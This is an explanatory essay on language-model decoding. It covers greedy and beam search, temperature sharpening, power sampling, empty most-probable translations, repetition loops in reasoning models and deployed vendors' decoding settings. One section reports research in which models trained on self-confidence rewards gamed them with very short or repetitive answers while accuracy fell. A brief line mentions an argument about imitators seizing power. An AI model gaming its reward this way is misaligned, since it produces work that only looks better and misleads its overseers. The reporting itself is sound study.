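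The k/q guarantee also requires a limit on how far an action's true value can exceed its score. Carey proves that without this limit, any departure from the human frequencies can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose one common human action does enormous hidden harm and another does enormous hidden good, and the two cancel out at human frequencies. A system that takes the harmful action slightly more often, or the good one slightly less often, can do great net harm. The proof covers every strategy other than exact imitation, so in this setting the guarantee fails even at a temperature of 0.7. This result describes the worst case, and a different shift in the frequencies could equally improve outcomes.

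### Is likelihood a proxy?

Greedy decoding maximises the probability of each next token, so one can argue that it is subject to Goodhart's law, just like a system that maximises human ratings. On this view, users want true or useful text, and likelihood is a proxy for those qualities.

Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment*, call the quality that users want utility and describe likelihood as a proxy for it. In their example, someone asks a model for the shortest first name of a US president, but the model's training ended before Joe Biden took office. Greedy decoding produces "James", because "Ja" is the most probable first token. Beam search finds "John", which is more probable as a whole answer. The right answer, "Joe", has a very low probability, so a better search for the most probable answer doesn't find it.

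In experiments by Josifoski and colleagues, likelihood was a good guide to utility when the model's training matched its use, and the choice of decoding method then made little difference. Likelihood was a worse guide when users wanted something other than typical text. GPT-2, for instance, learned to continue web pages, so the probability it gives to a continuation is a poor guide to whether the continuation is free of abuse. For such tasks, they recommend combining the likelihood with a separate model that estimates utility. Aboulalaâ uses decision theory to argue that picking the mode is the best policy only if an exact match counts as a success and every other output is an equally bad failure, a standard that doesn't suit essays.

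Likelihood measures how common something is and wasn't designed to measure how good it is. Greedy decoding takes the top option from a ranking that training has already fixed, rather than searching for outputs that a flawed score overvalues. If the model is accurate, the top option in a single choice is what people do most often. It may be a stereotype or a wrong answer to a puzzle, but it can't be a trick that no person would think of.

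This reply is convincing for single choices. Sharpening is an optimisation in the narrow mathematical sense, and when it goes wrong, it typically makes the model repeat an ordinary human mistake every time. It also increases the mistake's frequency by only a small factor, unless there are many options and none of them is common.

The reply depends on the model staying fixed. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning without known correct answers, where the reward comes from the model's own confidence or from a majority vote among its answers. In its analysis of the majority vote, each full round of training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant. If the constant is e, about 2.72, a 60% answer rises to 80% after one round and to 92% after two. Repeated rounds push the initial majority answer toward 100%,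 the share it gets under greedy decoding.

He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematics problems in this way. At first it improved as much as a model trained with the correct answers, but later its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. When they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, its answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

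Other rewards led to failures that had little to do with human mistakes. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model learned to write very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. When the reward was low entropy, it learned to pad its answers with repetition. In both cases, training found shortcuts to higher likelihood, much as a maximiser finds shortcuts to higher ratings.

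Decoding can't change the model in this way, but beam search does search many sequences for one with a high probability. It too favours short texts, because it multiplies the token probabilities, so the reply is less convincing for whole passages than for single choices.

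## Beam search and why the most probable text is often bad text

Beam search is riskier than greedy decoding because it looks for the most probable passage, which can be much less typical of people than the most probable single choice. When people can say something in thousands of ways, even the most probable way has a tiny probability and may be one that almost nobody would write.

### A tree with two openings

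Suppose 60% of people start their answer to a question with opening A and continue with one of ten equally common endings, while the other 40% start with opening B, which has only one ending. Each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the answer that starts with B has a probability of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

Greedy decoding picks A, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and then has to settle for one of the ten endings. Beam search with a width of two, which means that it keeps two partial outputs, finds the more probable answer:

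1. It keeps both openings, A at 0.6 and B at 0.4.
2. It extends both of them, which gives ten candidates at 0.06 and one at 0.4.
3. It keeps the two most probable candidates, the B answer and one of the A answers, and outputs the B answer.

Beam search with a width of one is the same as greedy decoding. A larger width helps, but it doesn't guarantee finding the most probable text. Suppose 40% of people start an answer with one opening, 35% with a second and 25% with a third. The first two openings each have ten equally likely endings, while the third has only one. The most probable full answer uses the third opening, with a probability of 25%, compared with at most 4% for any other. A beam of two misses it because it drops the third opening at the first step.

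Suppose that the A answers are all correct, in ten different wordings, and that the B answer is a mistake that people always word the same way. Most people get the question right, and so does greedy decoding, but beam search makes the mistake every time because, as with the film recommendations, the less popular answer's wording never varies.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole outputs

Low temperature can also work on tokens or on whole outputs. The usual method applies it to each token, and at T = 0.5 it raises A's share from 60% to 69%, as in the bat-and-ball example. The alternative is to apply the temperature to complete outputs. Each of the ten A answers then has a weight of 0.06² = 0.0036, which makes 0.036 in total, while the B answer has 0.4² = 0.16. B's share is 0.16/0.196, or about 82%. Here are the shares under each method, in per cent:

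| Method | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60 | 40 |
| Temperature 0.5 on each token | 69 | 31 |
| Temperature 0.5 on whole outputs | 18 | 82 |
| Greedy decoding | 100 | 0 |
| Beam search, width 2 | 0 | 100 |

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two kinds of temperature are equivalent, and prove that they are not. Token-level temperature adds up the ten A answers and then squares the total, while the other method squares each answer first. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, express the difference as a correction factor. With α = 1/T, sharpening whole outputs gives each possible next token the weight

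p(token)^α × Σ p(continuation | token)^α

where the sum runs over everything that could follow the token. The first part is ordinary low temperature. The second part is the correction, which is 1 for B but only 0.1 for A, because A has ten continuations with a squared probability of 0.01 each. An opening therefore loses weight if people continue it in many different ways.

A formula in Zenn and Geiping (2026), *When are likely answers right?*, shows which mistakes gain from this. For any feature f of the output,

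d E[f] / dα = Cov(f, log p)

A little more sharpening therefore makes a mistake more frequent if the outputs that contain it have a higher average log-probability than those that don't. In the tree, the averages are −0.9 for B and −2.8 for A, so B becomes more frequent. Sharpening favors common mistakes, but also short ones and ones that always have the same wording, since brevity and fixed wording both raise the probability of each output that contains the mistake.

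Karan and Du sharpen the probability distribution over whole outputs, a method they call power sampling, to get better reasoning out of models without reinforcement learning. Exact sampling would require a sum over all possible outputs, so they approximate it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and chooses randomly between the old and new versions, favouring the more probable one. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

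A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Qwen family solved 49.6% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, under plain sampling and 74.8% when whole outputs were sharpened with α = 4. Ordinary low temperature reached 69.0%, so most of that gain did not depend on sharpening whole outputs. Reinforcement learning brought the same model to 78.5%.

Later results are less favourable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried power sampling on three other models and found gains of 2 to 4 points over a temperature of 0.6 on the same problems. On harder problems from the American competition AIME, they found no consistent gain, and the share of outputs without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, while the share that ended in repetition went from 6.7% to 13.1%.

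Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that the existing methods sample from the sharpened distribution. They examined the faster method from *Power-SMC* (2026), which writes many outputs in parallel and repeatedly replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones. In a run with 64 outputs, all 64 descended from only six beginnings. A much simpler procedure gave most of the same gains. It wrote several low-temperature outputs in parallel and regularly kept only the most probable ones, which is close to beam search with some randomness. When they trained models to match the sharpened distribution much more closely, the benefits varied by model and task.

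The failure in the tree also occurs in practice. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) studied majority voting, where a model answers a question eight times and the most common answer wins. Switching to power sampling lowered the accuracy of the vote in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. In the setting they analysed most closely, sharpening raised the total probability of correct answers but raised the probability of the leading wrong answer by more. They explain that several moderately probable lines of reasoning may lead to the right answer while a single, very probable one leads to a wrong answer. If the A answers in the tree are correct, a majority vote of three is right 65% of the time under plain sampling and 9% at a whole-output temperature of 0.5.

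### Why the most probable output is untypical

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable run of 100 flips is 100 heads, since heads is the more probable result of every flip. Its probability is 0.6 to the power 100, or about one in 15 billion trillion. Any particular run with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable. But there are more than 10^28 such runs, with a combined probability of about 8%. A run has between 50 and 70 heads about 97% of the time.

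A model could therefore learn the coin's probabilities perfectly, and its most probable output would still look like flips of a coin that never lands tails. The run of 100 heads is too predictable to pass for real flips, because its average loss is only 0.51 per flip, while a typical run has an average loss of about 0.67, which is the coin's entropy.

Aboulalaâ applies this to writing. The most probable text is also the most predictable, so it gives the reader almost no information, whereas people regularly use words the reader did not expect. If a writer hedges each claim independently with a probability of 40%, the most probable text by that writer contains no hedges.

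Atypical text can also be better than typical text. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a collection of good 100-word stories in which every word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error. A typical story has ten errors, and only about one in 38,000 has none, but the most probable story is error-free. There are many ways to misspell a story, so each misspelled version is less probable than the clean one. But the most probable output is bad when the flawed outputs are less varied than the good ones.

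### The empty translation

The classic evidence that the most probable text can be bad comes from machine translation in the late 2010s, when nearly every system used beam search. Researchers had noticed that very wide beams produced shorter and worse translations, even though they should find more probable ones. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) worked out which translation was actually the most probable in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*.

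Their program first ran beam search to get one complete translation. It then went through the tree of possible translations branch by branch, and abandoned a branch as soon as its probability fell below that of the best complete translation so far. This loses nothing, because each additional token can only lower the probability. They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences, with German as the target language:

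| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The model's most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and almost always for sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search gave decent translations because it failed to find the most probable ones. Even with a beam width of 100, it missed them for 53.6% of the sentences. With a stronger model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

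Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, which they thought was biased towards short translations. When they required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the original, many were still less than half as long. But the most probable translation was usually fine when they fixed its length to that of the human translation. Exact search then scored slightly better than beam search, 37.9 against 37.0, on the roughly half of the sentences that they could search in reasonable time.

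Eikema and Aziz (2020) blame decoding in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*. They trained models to translate in both directions between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. They compared plain samples and beam search output with human translations of the same sentences on length, word frequencies and word order. The samples were mostly close to the human translations, so the models had learned the human statistics reasonably well. Beam search distorted those statistics. Its output was usually too short, and on nearly every measure it resembled the training data least.

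They also measured how thinly the models spread their probability. For each sentence, they drew 1,000 samples and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations among them. On sentences similar to the training data, the total averaged between 16% and 58%, depending on the languages. On separate test sets, it was between 0.2% and 9%. A translation with a probability of 0.07% has an even chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, but the output of beam search was often missing. On the test sets, it appeared for just under half of the sentences translated between English and German, and for only 5% to 8% of those involving Nepali or Sinhala.

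The empty translation was rare too. In each dataset, it appeared among the samples for at most a third of the sentences, and for those sentences it usually appeared only once in 1,000 samples. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey, explains that when every output has a tiny probability, a small error in the model's estimates can determine which one is ranked most probable.

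The samples matched human statistics, but they were not better translations. On METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, a single sample scored 22.4 on the test sets and beam search scored 28.6. Eikema and Aziz reply that a single random sample is not meant to be the final translation, and they recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the sample most similar to the others. Still, anyone who wants one good translation has a reason to use beam search, even if its output is less representative of what people write.

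### What later work found in language models

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still describes beam search as a good fit for translation and summarisation, where output length is fairly predictable, but a poor one for dialogue and stories. Aboulalaâ writes that chat and creative-writing systems had largely abandoned it by 2026.

Zenn and Geiping asked whether more probable outputs are more often correct. They tested eight decoding methods, including beam search, on six benchmarks with models from the Qwen and Olmo families. Across questions, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct, and this relationship was very strong on MATH500. But changing the method or its settings to get more probable answers did not reliably improve accuracy, and among several answers to the same question, probability was a poor guide to which were right. One plausible explanation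 is that easy questions lead to answers that are both probable and correct, and finding a more probable answer doesn't make a question easier.

Yoshida and colleagues repeated the exact search on LLaMA-7B, Meta's 2023 language model. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of the 1,000 instructions they gave it. For two versions further trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When LLaMA's most probable response was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer. The most probable response was more likely to be empty for requests that allowed many good responses.

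They argue that this can happen even if a model has learned the frequencies in its data perfectly. Suppose there are 2^100 equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, but once in a trillion times the training data contains one of ten bad texts instead, such as an empty one. Each bad text then has a probability of one in ten trillion, which is far higher than the probability of any particular good abstract. The most probable output of a perfect model is therefore a bad text, although plain sampling would produce a bad text only once in a trillion times.

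One of their examples from machine translation shows this on a small scale. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the model gave the empty translation a probability of about one in 2,700. The most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a probability of about one in 15,000. Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty translation falls as the original gets longer, but the probability of any particular good translation falls much faster.

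They disagree with Eikema and Aziz about giving up on probable text. When they searched for the most probable translation of a given length, it was almost always fluent and relevant, provided the length allowed for a full sentence. If the mode were simply arbitrary, ruling out the empty output in this way should have produced other arbitrary text. They also guided LLaMA's beam search with a classifier trained to recognise bad outputs. Human raters preferred the guided output in 55% of cases and the ordinary beam search output in 30.5%. These results suggest that, at least for short texts, only a small number of bad outputs are more probable than good text.

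Real translation models may well leave pages blank more often than human translators do. But better training alone would not solve the problem, because a decoding rule that looks for the most probable output can turn a one-in-a-trillion human slip into an error the system makes every time. Exact search over long outputs can therefore invalidate the argument that an imitator will almost never make mistakes that people almost never make, even if the imitation is perfect. Practical systems avoid the worst of these errors because their search is weak. In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, an empty translation was the most probable output for half of the sentences, but beam search with a width of ten never returned one.

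## Why low-temperature output falls into repetition

Endless repetition, like empty text, is a kind of degenerate text. Greedy decoding easily falls into it, even though it does no search.

Holtzman and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave the large version of GPT-2 the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. A passage counted as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured how probable GPT-2 found each text. The middle column below is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens:

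| Text | Typical probability per token | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 8% | 0.28% |
| Plain sampling | 4% | 0.22% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10% | 0.66% |
| Top-k (k = 40) at temperature 0.7 | 29% | 8.9% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 68% | 28.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 67% | 73.7% |

Plain sampling produced loops in 11 of 5,000 passages, close to the human rate of 14 in 5,000, even though stray tokens made its text as a whole much less probable than human writing. Greedy decoding made loops about 260 times as common as they are in human text. Beam search looped less than greedy decoding, but Holtzman and colleagues found that wider beams loop less mainly because they produce shorter passages.

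Human writing rarely stays highly probable for several tokens in a row. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed of conversation. They suggest that larger models trained in the same way would therefore have the same problem. But the coin example shows that this pattern can arise without any such motive.

### How a loop sustains itself

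Greedy text stays in a loop because each repetition makes the next one more probable. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model that assigns "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and fed it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, and further copies raised the probabilities again until they levelled off, even with strings of random words. The effect was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the kind that greedy decoding writes. In the Wikipedia articles, a whole sentence is immediately repeated only about 0.02% of the time.

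The first repetition also happens easily. A new sentence can take thousands of forms, each with a small probability, while a copy of the last sentence has only one. This gives the copy an advantage, as fixed wording did in the film recommendations.

Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, connect loops to an old worry about behaviour cloning, that one mistake can lead a model into situations absent from its training data. In their tests, about 93% of GPT-2's greedy passages ended in a loop, compared with fewer than 1% with top-k or nucleus sampling. The greedy text was often odd before the loop began. When they compared 50 of these pre-loop passages with what people had written at the same point, they identified the machine's version 78% of the time. This fits their explanation, but greedy decoding makes text bland anyway, so the oddness may be a side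 effect of the decoding method rather than the cause of the loop.

Some of the self-reinforcement may be accurate imitation. Suppose one text in 1,000 is a chant or a broken web page that repeats the same sentence over and over, while the writers of all other texts repeat a sentence 1% of the time. After two consecutive repeats, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the text is one of the repetitive ones, so a calibrated model gives a third repeat a probability of about 91%. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between loops in a model's output and repetition in its training text. When they blocked some of the model's attention to repeated words during training, loops became much rarer.

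A low temperature makes loops harder to leave. Suppose a loop is ten tokens long, and at every token the model assigns 99% probability to continuing the loop and 1% to a single alternative. Plain sampling leaves the loop after about ten rounds on average. At T = 0.5, the odds of continuing rise from 99 to 1 to 9,801 to 1, and leaving takes about 980 rounds. If the repetition has also raised the model's 99% to 99.9%, leaving takes about 100,000 rounds at the same temperature.

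Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares a model in a repetition loop to a particle in a well that deepens while the particle sits in it, until a random jolt knocks it out. In loops generated by GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models, the advantage of the repeated tokens grew with each round and then levelled off. Because it levels off, sampling at any temperature T above 0 would eventually end the loop, but the expected wait grows exponentially with 1/T. Larger models needed a higher temperature to leave the same kind of loop.

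Loops can make a system much slower. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that used greedy decoding to explain the code of financial software. In 75% to 80% of runs, the model got stuck in repetition somewhere, and the processing time rose from about 28 minutes to between 40 and 160. Beam search eliminated the loops, but only when it was set to stop after five finished outputs, which excludes loops because they never finish. Without that setting, the repetition rate was still 60%.

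### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives them thousands of tokens in which to start repeating themselves. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They ran each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), for a total of 7,200 responses per model. They counted a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. They chose this strict definition because a looser one, 10 tokens appearing 10 times, mostly added harmless cases, such as a formula the solution needed repeatedly.

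All nine models looped at low temperatures, and they looped less as the temperature rose. Several were students, small models trained to imitate the text of a larger teacher model. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a student with 1.5 billion parameters, looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A 7-billion-parameter student of the same teacher looped in 10%.

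Looping was also more common on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by how often each model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. With greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter student looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones.

A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as its teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops. Unlike their other models, the Phi-4 reasoning family looped more on easy problems. These models often found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to present it, which happens more often on easy problems because the models solve more of them.

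Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Circular Reasoning* about the role of model size and of learning from a teacher. They wrote 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles, and found no significant correlation between looping and either factor. At a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters looped on 29%, 27% and 31% of the problems. A student of DeepSeek-R1 built on the 8-billion-parameter model looped on only 15%. But among three R1 students built on older Qwen models, the rate fell with size, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. Another R1 student, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, looped on 41%, so the type of model seems to matter as well. Many of the problems require hundreds of digits, and loops of digits were about as common in models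 without reasoning training.

Loops of whole statements were rare in models that had only gone through the imitation stage, at about 2% or less, but reached 45% in one reasoning model. Pipis and colleagues also found that several models looped far more after reasoning training. They suggest that the training texts are a likely cause, because they contain a lot of restating and backtracking that a model can fall back on.

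### How a minority habit becomes a constant one

In the bat-and-ball example, greedy decoding led the model to make a mistake every time because most people made it. Pipis and colleagues show that greedy decoding can also lead a model to constantly do something people do only occasionally, if the model is bad at predicting what they usually do.

Suppose people partway through a proof write the right next step 90% of the time and restate what they already know 10% of the time. Suppose also that there are 20 equally common kinds of problem, each with a different next step, and that the model can't tell them apart. Restating is easy to learn because it is available in every problem.

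The model's best strategy in training is to match the frequencies across all 20 kinds of problem, since that minimises the loss. Restating accounts for 10% of the actions, and each of the 20 next steps accounts for a twentieth of the remaining 90%, which is 4.5%. The model therefore gives restating a probability of 0.10 and each possible next step 0.045. In general, if people take the easy action with probability p and the model confuses the right action with others, so that there are n candidates in all, the model learns

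P(easy action) = p and P(each candidate) = (1 − p)/n

This is Proposition 3.1 of Pipis and colleagues. Here is how often two models would restate in this example, in per cent. One has learned to recognise the right step, and the other confuses it with the 19 others:

| Method | Recognises the right step | Confuses 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10 | 10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.2 | 19.8 |
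| Temperature 0.2 | less than 0.01 | 73.0 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 100 |

Sharpening stops a model from restating if it gives the right next step the highest probability, but makes it restate constantly if it gives restating the highest probability. If restating leaves the second model with the same probabilities as before, greedy decoding restates again and the output loops. A person who restated 10% of the time, independently at each step, would do so ten times in a row once in ten billion attempts.

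Plain sampling keeps the habit at 10% in both models, but the confused model still does worse than people. It takes the right step only 4.5% of the time, and in the remaining 85.5% of cases it writes a step from a different kind of problem, which nobody in the training data did. As with the meeting announcements, the model matches the frequencies but lacks the knowledge behind them.

Greedy decoding always picks the easy action when p is greater than 1/(n + 1). With 20 candidates, this includes any habit that people follow more than 4.8% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, the model would always take an action that people take once in 500 cases. Greedy decoding is therefore assured to pick what people do most often only if the model can tell the relevant situations apart. This problem affects Cohen and Hutter's argument about extreme acts less, since seizing power is hardly an easy default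 that people fall back on in all kinds of situations.

The proposition describes an extreme case where the model has learned nothing about which step is right. If it had learned enough to give the right step a probability of 12%, greedy decoding would take that step every time and do far better than plain sampling. A small difference in what a model has learned can therefore determine whether it always succeeds or always fails with greedy decoding, which may be why loops are so much more common on hard problems.

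The proposition is also limited because greedy decoding chooses tokens rather than whole actions. If all 20 next steps begin with the word "So", that word has a probability of 90%, and greedy decoding picks it instead of restating. It then picks one of the 20 steps, which will usually be wrong but won't necessarily start a loop. The proposition therefore predicts greedy output best when the candidates begin with different tokens.

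That is the case in an artificial task Pipis and colleagues used to test the idea. They trained small models on walks through a map with a start, a junction and five branches, one of which led to a goal. Each location was a single token. At every step, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. The right branch was hard to learn, so the proposition predicts a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14 for each branch, less than the 0.3 for going back.

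Under greedy decoding, the model did often shuttle between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, although picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. With shorter branches, the model learned which one was right, and the loops disappeared. They came back when Pipis and colleagues trained much smaller models on the shorter branches. (They later found a technical mistake in these artificial experiments and retrained the models, which changed some of the numbers but not the main conclusions.)

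In the same task, a little repetition in the training data was enough to make loops self-reinforcing. When one training walk in 1,000 only moved back and forth, the probability of going back rose towards 1 as a loop continued, which didn't happen without those walks. At a temperature of 0.2, adding them raised the average number of returns to the start from about 6 to 34.

### Errors that recur

Loops can also arise when every option is easy to learn. In another version of the map task, the training walks chose one of the five branches at random, followed it to the end, and went back to the start if the goal wasn't there. A perfect imitator would give each branch a probability of 20%. The trained model made only small errors, such as giving one branch 25% and another 15%, but it tended to make the same errors each time it returned to the junction.

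The model's top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits and, as in the 51/49 split, a tiny difference decided every choice. Greedy decoding therefore took the most visited branch about 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases. At the higher temperatures that Pipis and colleagues tested, the model reached it about 99% of the time. If the errors had changed randomly between visits, greedy decoding would also have kept trying different branches and soon found the goal.

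The model's preference seems to come at least partly from what it had learned, not just from copying its own earlier choices. Its second choice, which greedy decoding never takes, was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits.

Pipis and colleagues then changed the training walks, lowering the probability of taking each already-tried branch by 10 percentage points. Greedy decoding on the resulting model never revisited a branch and always found the goal. It had again turned a mild tendency in the training data into something the model always did, but this time the tendency was useful.

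A similar pattern appeared in one of the real responses. OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It repeatedly made the same mistake about the sum of the digits, reached a contradiction and started again. When the teacher continued from the first contradiction, it found the mistake at once in all five attempts.

### What a higher temperature leaves unrepaired

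Many developers recommend a fairly high temperature for reasoning models to prevent loops. This works well when the model's errors are small. In the version of the map task with five equally good branches, walks at a temperature of 1 were about as long as a perfect imitator's (29.6 steps against 29.9).

Raising the temperature works less well when the model hasn't learned the right step. When Pipis and colleagues made the right branch hard to learn and included occasional wrong turns in the training walks, the model's walks at a temperature of 1 took 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect imitator. The loops were mostly gone, but the model still gave the right branch too little probability and needed repeated attempts to take it. Real student models also wrote much longer responses than their teacher at high temperatures, even though they no longer looped much.

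Other studies found that randomness doesn't always remove the loops either. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examines failed attempts at the 2025 AIME problems and counts how often a model kept returning to a line of reasoning it had already found to be wrong. For a 1.5-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 83% under greedy decoding and 48% under nucleus sampling. For a 7-billion-parameter student, the rates were 52% and 38%. Duan and colleagues still found loops of digits at a temperature of 1. Farid tried three methods that react when GPT-2 starts to loop, such as raising the temperature at that point. All three removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

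One of the AIME responses shows the underlying problem most directly. The task was to pair up twelve letters at random, sort the pairs alphabetically, and find the probability that the last pair contains the letter G. OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck restating that the letters within each pair are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues had the student and its teacher each continue the response 50 times from just before the final loop. GPT-5 then checked which continuations contained an idea that would help solve the problem. At a temperature of 0.7, one of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At a temperature of 1, 8 of the student's did and 32 of the teacher's.

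## Which decoding settings deployed systems use

Partly to avoid loops, chatbot developers have moved to higher temperatures. In early 2025, some of the best-known reasoning models had a recommended temperature of 0.6. By late 2026, DeepSeek and Google used 1 as their standard value, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped letting users change the temperature on many of their newer models. Chatbots therefore sample with the probabilities they have learned more often than they used to. But post-training has changed those probabilities, so a chatbot's output at a temperature of 1 can still be much less varied than the writing of the people it learned from.

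### Recommended settings for open models

Developers of openly downloadable models publish recommended settings in a document called a model card, and whoever runs the model decides whether to follow them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) lists the recommended temperatures for three models from 2025: 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and 1 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

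DeepSeek has since switched to plain sampling for most uses. The running instructions in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* list a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 1.0, which excludes no tokens. NVIDIA dates that model's release to April 2026. The model card for an August update, copied in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, also lists a temperature of 1.0 but lowers top-p to 0.95 for agentic work, where the model carries out a task in many steps.

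The recommended settings for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 models, from 2026, vary by task. A copy of one model card hosted by Interfaze, a software company, recommends a temperature of 1.0 for general tasks when the model reasons before it answers, and 0.6 for precise coding. For general tasks without reasoning, a copy of another Qwen3.6 card at OneThingAI recommends a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. These values don't seem to be finely tuned. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the user PhilippeEiffel pointed out that one card gave two different truncation settings for the same kind of work.

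Here is what some of these settings would do to the nurse example if the model had learned the human frequencies exactly. The last three columns are in per cent:

| Setting | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | she | they | been |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 1.0 | 1.0 | none | 50 | 15 | 5 |
| Qwen3.6, reasoning, general tasks | 1.0 | 0.95 | 20 | 53 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6, reasoning, precise coding | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 | 70 | 9 | 0 |
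| Qwen3.6, no reasoning, general tasks | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 | 79 | 0 | 0 |

A top-p of 0.95 at a temperature of 1 removes the typing error and hardly changes the rest. The last row, with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, is much further from the human frequencies than you might expect from its settings. The temperature alone would leave "they" at 11%, but it also raises the combined share of "she" and "he" to just over 80%, so the top-p of 0.8 then removes everything else, including "they".

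The last setting also includes a presence penalty of 1.5, which makes the model less likely to reuse any token already in its answer. Before the temperature is applied, the penalty divides the odds of such a token by e^1.5, or about 4.5. This discourages loops, but it is another reason the model's word frequencies differ from people's, since people repeat ordinary words all the time.

### Commercial models with fixed settings

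Google first advised against lowering the temperature and later disabled the setting. For Gemini 3, released in November 2025, it recommended keeping the temperature at 1.0. Its *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* extends the advice to top-p and top-k for all Gemini 3 models.

In July 2026, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores any values the user chooses. Its defaults are a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. In the nurse example, these would give the same result as Qwen's general setting with reasoning. Gemini 3.7 Flash also ignores custom values, and Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests that developers who want more consistent output set the amount of reasoning and the output format instead. Google's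 later *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to delete the decoding settings from their code.

Anthropic made similar changes. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, developers could set temperature or top-p but no longer both at once. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that Claude Opus 4.7 (April), Opus 4.8 (May) and Sonnet 5 (June) return an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. Code that sets these parameters can also fail on Haiku 5.5, released in October. Users of these models can't follow Anthropic's older advice to choose a temperature near 0 for analytical work. The older Sonnet 4.6 still accepted non-default values in November 2026.

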